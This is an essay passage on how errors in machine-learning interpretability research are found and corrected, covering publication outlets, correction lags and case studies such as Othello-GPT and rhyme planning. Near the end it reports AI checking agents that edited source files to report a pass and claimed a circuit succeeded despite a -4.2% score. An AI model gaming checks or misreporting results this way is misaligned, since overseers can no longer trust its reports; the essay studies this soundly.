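Distill was an online journal, started by Chris Olah and others, that published interactive articles about machine learning. *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, appeared there in a series that invited short articles and critical commentary. In 2019 the journal also published a discussion of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples. The discussion put six comments from other researchers, including Nakkiran's little-cited critique, on one page with the original authors' responses.

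This arrangement was unusually good for people submitting corrections. Editors chose the comments, the authors had to engage with them in public, and readers who found one side of the argument also found the other. But it took a lot of work, and in July 2021 the editors announced an indefinite pause, citing burnout among volunteers and growing doubt about whether authors needed a journal when they could publish interactive articles themselves. The second reason makes sense for someone with a new result and a good website, but less so for someone with a correction, who needs the criticized authors to respond and their readers to see it.

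ICLR began its Blogposts track the following year, with a format that resembles Distill's. Authors write a web article instead of a conventional paper, reviewers assess it, and the conference hosts the accepted posts on a permanent site. The posts aren't part of the main proceedings, but they have authors, a date and a standard citation. Organizers have asked for posts that explain or reinterpret published work, point out its shortcomings, discuss reproducibility, or describe ideas that didn't work, and a correction fits at least three of these categories.

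In the first calls for posts, organizers barred authors from promoting their own or their lab's past papers. Authors had to declare connections with the people they wrote about, and reviewers had to judge whether the post was critical and objective enough. Organizers later relaxed the rules on conflicts of interest but still required authors to declare them. The ban on self-promotion suits outside critics very well. It is a bit awkward for self-corrections, since explaining what was wrong with one's own paper also draws attention to it, though a reviewer could presumably tell a correction from an advertisement.

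A NeurIPS 2019 workshop subtitled "A Venue for Self-Reflection in ML Research" invited researchers to write retrospectives about their own papers, including flaws they had since noticed. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (2020) summarizes the discussion there. Authors know best which results they nearly left out, so such a venue could collect corrections that no outsider would find. However, it relies on people volunteering to lower their own paper's reputation, and the format hasn't become a regular part of the large conferences.

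### Feature geometry and random words

Golechha and colleagues (2025) published a correction called "Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models" in the ICLR Blogposts track. They had already posted a version on LessWrong in December 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues list the work among their examples of published refutations.

It concerns a claim by Kiho Park and colleagues about how language models arrange categories such as "animal" and "bird". A model has a vector for each word it can output. After rescaling the space of these vectors, Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each category from the vectors of its words. They reported that the vector for a parent category ("animal") is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector ("bird") and the parent's. They also reported that the vectors for a set of alternatives, such as "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile",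 form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). The work won a prize at an interpretability workshop in 2024 and appeared at ICLR in 2025.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether these patterns also appear where they shouldn't. They used random groups of words and emotion words, where one would expect "joy" and "sadness" to point in roughly opposite directions. They found perpendicular vectors and simplices in these cases too, and concluded that both results are trivially true in spaces with very many dimensions.

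Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, which is a simplex with four vertices. In Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional space, four points will almost never lie in one plane, so finding a tetrahedron there isn't evidence about how the model represents animals.

A simplified calculation shows how perpendicular vectors can also come for free. Suppose that $v$ is the vector for "animal", chosen so that every animal word $x$ has the same component along it, with $v \cdot x = v \cdot v$. Let $m$ be the average of the bird words. Since every bird word is an animal word, $v \cdot m = v \cdot v$ as well, and so

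$$v \cdot (m - v) = v\cdot m - v \cdot v = 0.$$

The calculation doesn't use the meaning of the words. It works for any group of words and any subgroup as long as a suitable $v$ exists, which is nearly always true when the space has more dimensions than the group has words. The actual estimation procedure is more complicated, but the example shows why random groups are a necessary control.

The correction uses the same idea as testing saliency maps on networks with random weights, and has the same limits. It shows that the two measurements can't distinguish a meaningful hierarchy from an arbitrary grouping, but leaves open whether the model represents hierarchies in some other way. Someone could still find evidence for the original idea with a measurement that random words don't pass.

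The track suited this correction. Its main point is short and visual, readers can follow it without a new method, and a main-track reviewer might well have asked for an alternative theory. The correction also appeared at the same conference as the original, which is about the best timing possible, but the conference didn't link the two, as usual.

### Workshops

Workshops differ a lot in what they want and in how permanent their papers are.

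| Workshop | Main interest | Status of papers |
|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP | How language models work, since 2018 | Archival proceedings, with a non-archival option |
| Mechanistic Interpretability workshop | Mechanisms inside neural networks | Non-archival |
| I Can't Believe It's Not Better | Methods that should have worked but didn't | Mostly non-archival; some editions published selected papers |
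| Insights from Negative Results in NLP | Failures and instability in language processing | Archival proceedings |

The non-archival option is useful to a researcher who isn't sure how strong her correction is. She can present it, get feedback from people who know the original work, and later submit a better version to a conference. The saliency tests went from a workshop to a conference this way. But if she never writes the second version, the correction may survive only as a PDF on a workshop page.

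Some organizers have asked for criticism. The 2018 NeurIPS workshop *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* invited papers of three to four pages on flawed intuitions and on negative results, including ways existing algorithms fail. The organizers preferred authors to explain a failure but wrote that this was "not essential" if the result was interesting on its own. This makes a correction much less work, because explaining a failure can take much longer than finding it. They also warned that the workshop was "not a venue for settling scores or character attacks". Four pages are enough to show that a circuit's score drops sharply on new prompts, but probably not to satisfy a reader who suspects a bug in the critic's code.

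The workshop on negative results in language processing has invited similar material, such as simple baselines that do suspiciously well and published results that change with the random seed. Submissions to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" have tended to need more explanation of why a plausible method failed. A failed replication without an explanation therefore suits the first workshop better.

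The two interpretability workshops have the most relevant audiences. When a paper corrects a claim about a circuit, more people there will know the circuit than at a general workshop on failure. The reviewers will also work on the same methods, which can help or hinder the correction. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers at any of these workshops are corrections, or how often reviewers reject corrections.

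### Othello-GPT

The BlackboxNLP workshop published one of the field's best-known reinterpretations. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) had trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They used probes to test whether its activations could be used to tell which squares were empty, black or white. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to keep track of the board and represented it nonlinearly.

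Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) showed that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The model plays both sides, so it would naturally track which discs belong to the player about to move. When they trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probes did about as well as the earlier nonlinear ones.

A little algebra explains the earlier failure. For an occupied square, let $c$ be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let $s$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 otherwise. Then

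$$c = s\,t.$$

Suppose the model has a direction that stores $s$ perfectly. A linear probe for colour can use it only if $s$ and $c$ are correlated. But $s\,c = s^2 t = t$, and $t$ averages about zero because black and white take turns. The direction is therefore useless to a linear probe for colour, while a nonlinear probe can recover colour by learning to multiply $s$ by $t$. The first probes needed nonlinearity because they were trained to predict colour rather than $s$.

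Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the relevant direction to the activations, and the model's choice of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues had made similar edits with a more complicated procedure that adjusted the activations step by step.

The correction mostly strengthened the original claim. The case that the model tracks the board is stronger if a simple direction stores the state of each square, and only the word "nonlinear" had to be dropped. Wattenberg also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so this was partly a self-correction, and probably an easy one to accept.

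Nanda described the linear representation in an Alignment Forum post in March 2023, five months after the first preprint, and the BlackboxNLP workshop paper came out in December. Posting on the forum made the result public sooner, while the workshop provided review and a permanent paper to cite. Many people have cited it, often as evidence that networks represent concepts as directions. A workshop paper can evidently earn a lot of credit when it gives readers a positive result to use, although having Nanda and Wattenberg as authors probably helped.

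### The outlets compared

In the table below, the entries on checking and permanence follow from how the outlets work. The entries on credit are judgements based on the cases above and in earlier sections, since nobody has measured what employers think of each outlet. Much of the trouble with uptake comes from poor links between corrections and the original papers, which the table also covers. Distill's discussion page did more than any current outlet to connect a paper with criticism of it.

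| Outlet | Speed | Checking | Permanence | Link to the original | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Same day | Comments and votes after posting | Usually years, but authors can edit | Direct only if the original is on the same forum | Reputation among specialists; little on a formal CV |
| Reproducibility challenge, through TMLR | About three months to a decision, at any time of year | Full review, published openly | Archival journal | None on the original paper | A journal paper, sometimes with a certification and a conference presentation |
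| ICLR Blogposts | Months; one deadline a year | Peer review | Permanent site, outside the main proceedings | None on the original paper | A citable post at a major conference |
| Non-archival workshop | Often one to three months, when there is a suitable workshop | Light review | Depends on the workshop's site | None | Feedback and contacts; authors can publish again elsewhere |
| Archival workshop | Similar | Peer review | Permanent proceedings | None | A publication, usually less prestigious than a main-track paper |
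| Main track | About four months from submission, after a fixed deadline | Full review, with novelty often counting | Permanent proceedings | None on the original paper | The most, if reviewers accept it |

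## How incentives and venues affect the speed at which errors are caught

Posting a correction on a forum instead of waiting for a conference can make it public several months earlier. This shortens the delay substantially if the error would otherwise have lasted a year, but only slightly if nobody was going to look for it for six years. The total delay consists of correction lag, which is the time it takes to find the error and make it public, and uptake delay, which is the time other researchers then take to account for it.

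### What could shorten each part

The time needed to find an error depends on how many people check the claim and how well they check it. If $n$ people a year check it independently, and each has a chance $q$ of noticing the flaw, finding it takes about $1/(nq)$ years on average. If each check has a one-in-four chance of success, that is two years with two checks a year and one year with four. Course assignments, bounties and paid replication teams increase $n$. They raise $q$ less, because most of the people they recruit are students. More credit for corrections might attract experienced researchers, though mainly to famous papers.

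Once someone has found an error, a forum post or a journal without deadlines can make it public sooner than a conference. But people often delay for reasons unrelated to the outlet. Roe, for example, declined in a forum post to name the paper he distrusted, because a fair account would take more work. This part of the delay would be shorter if people were paid to write up what they find, if the original authors answered promptly, and if critics were less afraid of annoying them.

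Whether researchers take up a correction depends mainly on whether readers of the original come across it. Links from the original paper would help, as would discussion pages like Distill's. More credit for the critic would probably help less. The ego depletion replication was widely cited, but most papers citing the classic study still did not cite the replication.

The refutations track that Schaeffer and colleagues want could get errors found sooner by rewarding critics, and could help readers learn of those errors sooner by linking papers to their critiques. It could also delay disclosure if critics kept quiet about errors until the next deadline.

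### Dates in seven cases

The table gives lags in months, counted from the first public version of each claim. A reviewed correction is dated by the conference or workshop where it appeared.

| Case | Original claim | First public correction | Reviewed correction | Lag to first / reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (guided backpropagation) | December 2014 | May 2018, workshop paper | December 2018, NeurIPS | 41 / 48 |
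| Cat-and-car neuron | March 2020 | October 2026, online essay | None known | 79 / – |
| Othello-GPT | October 2022 | March 2023, forum post | December 2023, BlackboxNLP | 5 / 14 |
| Group operations | February 2023 | December 2023, preprint by Stander and colleagues | July 2024, ICML | 10 / 17 |
| Subspace patching | March 2023 | August 2023, forum post | May 2024, ICLR | 5 / 14 |
| SAE features in Claude | May 2024 | January 2026, preprint | None known | 20 / – |
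| Planning in poems | March 2025 | September 2026, preprint | None known | 18 / – |

Some of these dates are debatable. The saliency tests covered several methods, and for integrated gradients, which came out in 2017, the lag was only about a year. The lag for the Claude work would be much shorter if Heap and colleagues' early 2025 test of SAEs on random networks counted as a correction. The last two entries, which the following sections describe, narrow the original claims more than they refute them.

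In the four cases with a reviewed version, that version appeared seven to nine months after the first public correction. The first correction itself took between five months and over six years to appear. So in these cases the choice of outlet could have changed the timing of a correction by less than a year, and most of the variation came before the first correction. Nobody recorded when each critic first suspected a problem, so the table doesn't show how long it took to find each error and how long to write it up. For the cat-and-car neuron, though, nearly all the delay must have been in finding the error, since Cammarata says he saw the answer almost as soon as he asked the question.

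The two shortest lags both ended in Alignment Forum posts, but this is weak evidence that forums speed up corrections, because Neel Nanda wrote or co-wrote both posts. He is well known, reads new work quickly and gets attention easily, so he would probably have published a fast correction in any outlet.

The table also contains only errors that somebody caught, which makes correction look faster than it is, especially for recent claims. Suppose that errors take 24 months to catch on average, with the same chance of discovery every month. Nineteen months after publication, critics would have caught about 55% of them, with an average lag of about 8 months. The other 45% would be missing from a table like this one.

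A long lag before a correction doesn't show that poor incentives caused the delay. The claim may have been hard to test, or the correction may have needed an idea that nobody had yet. To measure the effect of an incentive, one would have to compare similar claims with and without a bounty, or count checks before and after a new track opened. The closest thing to direct evidence is one person's account that the poetry study in the table was written for the 2026 BlackboxNLP workshop's special track on the reproducibility of interpretability analyses. The track can't fully explain that study, though, because its author had already published on the same question in April 2026.

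### Planning in poems

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it ended the next line with "rabbit". A model could choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word, or choose it in advance and write the line to end on it.

To tell these apart, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computations inside a model's layers with a few active features at a time. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed those features and injected one for "green", which changed the last word only when they did it at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

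In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public transcoders and one consumer graphics card. In his first experiments, the prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final rhyme. He suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, injected a feature for a different one, and moved this intervention from token to token.

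In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked at a single position, so the plots look much like Anthropic's. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh, never the newline. Only two combinations made the injected word likely enough to change the text much (probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85). In four, its probability stayed below one in 200,000. Random features also tended to have their strongest effect at the last token, though that effect was far weaker. The peak there is therefore weak evidence about rhyme, since anything added at the last token affects the next word most directly.

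A model with one word left to write has nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at the newline, intervened there, and let the model write the whole last line.

| Model and transcoder | Lines written | Opened with the injected word | Ended in its rhyme group | Ended in that group without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 703 | 38 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
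| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 470 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 180 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In most of these runs, the intervention strongly affected the next word but almost nothing after it. Injecting "around" produced lines such as "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word but still ends in the poem's rhyme.

Jacopin suspected that the apparent small success in the first row, a rise from 21 to 38, came from lines that repeated the word he had inserted, so he counted again using only lines without that word. Of these, 17 ended in the new rhyme without the intervention and none did with it. He concluded that the intervention removes real changes of rhyme, but he had too little data to support this. With the intervention, only 17 lines lacked the word, and at the normal rate fewer than one of them would have ended in the new rhyme. His main conclusion doesn't depend on the recount,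 because no result in the table is close to 70%.

Jacopin points out a weakness in these tests. He searched for features that make the model write particular words, whereas Anthropic's researchers started from a completed line and traced which features had led to it. He would have missed a plan stored in another kind of feature, so he ran a test without a transcoder. He took two poems identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each, and copied the newline's activations at every layer from one to the other. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. Only Gemma rhymed reliably enough for this test. The original rhyme word was also still in the prompt, where the model could read it again, so the newline may hold information about the rhyme without controlling it.

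Jacopin says that he reproduced the shape of Anthropic's figure but not the mechanism behind it, and calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation. That seems right, because he estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is hundreds or thousands of times larger than his models. Hanna and Ameisen, who reproduced rhyme planning on open Qwen3 models in 2026, found that it gets stronger with model size. Jacopin's results count against the idea that language models in general plan this way, but don't affect the claim about Claude.

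He also complains that the original gives no steering strength (how much of a feature to add), no baseline probabilities, and no table of numbers behind its interactive figures. Without these details, a replicator could guess one setting wrong and honestly report a very different result. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across his combinations. In one of them, swapping the injected feature for another plausible choice changed the increase in the word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though the word started out so unlikely that even the larger increase raised its probability to only 0.009.

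### The coffee feature

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAEs find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that strengthening a feature steers the model towards its concept. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, whereas Anthropic's largest SAE had 34 million features for a single layer.

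The basic result appeared again. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When asked to continue "My favorite drink is", the model normally wrote about margaritas, but strengthening the feature made it write about coffee. Weakening the feature removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

Other features didn't match their labels, which a second language model had written from text where each feature was active. A "references to coffee" feature in layer 29 responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. A feature for Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". A feature for "coff" isn't very surprising in layer 29, which is close to the output, where a model is choosing its next few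 letters. That explanation is weaker for the Morocco feature, which was in layer 18.

Ronge and colleagues also found five coffee features in layer 18 with slightly different labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". They wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly every feature responded to them. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have responded more strongly to its own terms than the other four did, but only two of the five met this test.

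Steering was unreliable as well. Strengthening a tennis feature a little changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and doubling that strength changed it to tennis. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8. But Ronge and colleagues show only one continuation per setting, sampled with some randomness. A model that gives different answers across samples might switch from baseball to soccer by chance, so the tennis example needs many more samples.

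The researchers say their examples aren't representative. They argue, fairly, that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use these methods for safety. The examples can't show what share of features have bad labels, or whether the fault lies with the SAEs, the labels or the smaller model. Anthropic's own researchers had written that such labels are only hypotheses. The paper mostly corrects the impression a reader gets from a few well-chosen features, and readers who had only seen the Golden Gate Bridge feature probably needed it.

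### Closed models, missing code and compute

Outsiders couldn't repeat either experiment on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights or activations. They had to wait for open models with suitable SAEs or transcoders, and then argue about whether a different result was a failure to replicate or came from a difference between models. Better rewards for critics wouldn't solve these problems, but a company could solve both by running the test itself or by giving a few outsiders access.

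Closed models explain only part of the delay. The Llama SAEs that Ronge and colleagues used came out in 2024, so someone could have found the coffin example about a year earlier with a laptop and a free website.

Some claims take more compute to check than others. Jacopin ran everything on one graphics card, which limited him to small models. These rhymed 0% of the time without example lines to prime them, and the rate reached only 78% even with good priming. Finding the smallest model that plans its rhymes would need larger models than his card could hold. Missing code also slows people down, because they have to rewrite experiments before they can question them.

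Yet the two longest lags in the table are for the claims that were easiest to check. Guided backpropagation and InceptionV1 were both openly available and ran on ordinary hardware. Researchers could have tested the first by randomizing a network's weights in 2015, and could have looked again at the second's cat-and-car pictures in 2021. Perhaps nobody doubted the claims enough to check them, or those who did saw no reason to spend a month on it. The dates are consistent with either explanation.

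### Checks by AI agents

If too few people check papers, AI agents might do some of the checking. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to check interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. It answers a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the code computes what the report describes. A fresh agent then tries to reproduce the numbers from the plan and the code without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent tests whether the finding holds on a new model or new data.

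The researchers tried it on 30 projects. People wrote 10 of them, including the code for ROME. AI agents produced the other 20, 10 by replicating known results and 10 by investigating open questions such as how a model detects sarcasm.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and the checks on whether the code ran properly failed 60% of the time on average. These figures make the research sound worse than it is, because repetitive code counted as a failure and because the system checked each project three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one. If each run wrongly fails sound work 10% of the time, at least one of three independent runs will do so 27% of the time. On average, the human-written projects passed 78.9% of the checks.

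Some of the problems were serious. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit, although the circuit on its own scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. Another calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the full dataset gave 0.72. In the human-written projects, the system found that one paper was missing code for two of its experiments and that a file in another project wouldn't open. These last two problems stop outsiders from checking a paper, but don't show that its claims are wrong.

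Three of the researchers checked the same projects with the same questions, and agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the answers. The system found 67 of the 87 failures they identified, and 51 more. The researchers averaged 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours for the human-written ones, while the system typically took from under half an hour to about an hour. However, only one person judged each project, and all three had helped to build the system or write the paper about it. In early runs the agent sometimes edited the source files so that it could report a pass, and its answers tended to be lenient when a question was ambiguous. Stricter instructions mostly stopped this, but an author would still want someone to check the agent's results.

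In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a harder task. They chose 16 recent papers on nine interpretability topics and gave each system only the claim to test, without the paper or its code. The agents had to design the experiment themselves, which is closer to reimplementing a study than rerunning it. Three human experts then scored how reliable each attempt was.

| What the experts scored | Mechanist's score |
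|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Experimental design | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of results | 86.5% |

Mechanist scored about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code on these measures, partly because it comes with instructions for 32 interpretability methods. In one experiment, for example, it used the steering method the task specified, while Claude Code substituted another.

These scores rate the agents' work and don't measure how many of the 16 claims were true. One criterion is whether the agent's interpretation agrees with the original paper or plausibly explains any difference. That is reasonable when the paper is right, but when it is wrong, an agent that finds the error has to do extra work for the same score.

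An agent's underlying model may also have learned the answer in training, even if the agent isn't given the paper, because the best-known circuits have appeared in many papers and tutorials. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is why the agent with the −4.2% circuit reported success. Such an agent would confirm a famous result even if its own experiment failed, so it would be poor at finding errors. Choosing recent papers, as Wang and colleagues did, makes memorized answers less likely. Claims about how models behave have a further problem, since a newer model may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment and recognize it as a test.

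Even an honest agent could miss most of the errors in the table. An agent that reran the first Othello probes would have reproduced the published numbers and approved them, because the mistake was in the choice of labels. Agents seem better suited at present to finding missing files, unreported choices and numbers that can't be reproduced.

They also do little about the second part of the delay. In the earlier worked example, suppose that the first check takes 2 hours instead of 25. An accepted correction must then be worth

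$$\frac{0.1}{0.3}\left(150 + \frac{2}{0.2}\right) \approx 53 \text{ credits}$$

for checking to pay as well as original research. That is well below the earlier 92, but further speed would hardly help, because checking now takes only 10 of the 160 hours behind each correction. Writing up was sometimes the slow part at Second Look too. If agents flag hundreds of possible errors and nobody has time to confirm them, the errors will just wait at a later stage.

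### Corrections that are wrong

Rushing to shorten the second part of the delay can also produce bad corrections. Critics had to revise their first versions of both the saliency tests and the attack on "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". A mistaken correction must itself be corrected, which takes more time, and many who read the first correction won't see the second.

Jacopin is unusually open about his mistakes. In his April paper, he described his position tests as replicating Anthropic's figure, although he had found a different position. His code also read feature activations from the wrong point in the network, so it showed three rhyme features as active on the last token. When he read them from the right point, all three were exactly zero.

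The first version of his new study then overcorrected, concluding that the models improvise. It used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, too few to detect a change of rhyme in less than about 40% of lines. After the workshop's reviewers objected, he reran the experiment with 8,640 lines, withdrew the conclusion about improvisation, and found that a drop in rhyming he had reported for Llama didn't recur. He would not have discovered that the injected word jumps to the start of the line if a reviewer hadn't asked how small an effect the experiment could detect. Nothing suggests that he had rushed, but if he had posted the first version on a forum, he would have published the stronger and less reliable conclusion.

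A critic can post her measurement, code and settings before writing a full paper, and wait to judge the claim until the authors have replied and someone has tried a larger sample. A report that she couldn't get the result on particular models is useful to anyone about to build on the claim, and it stays true even if the cause turns out to be a bug or a difference in scale. The priority rule discourages such early reports, since the first person to call a famous result false is likely to get more credit than the first to report some odd measurements.
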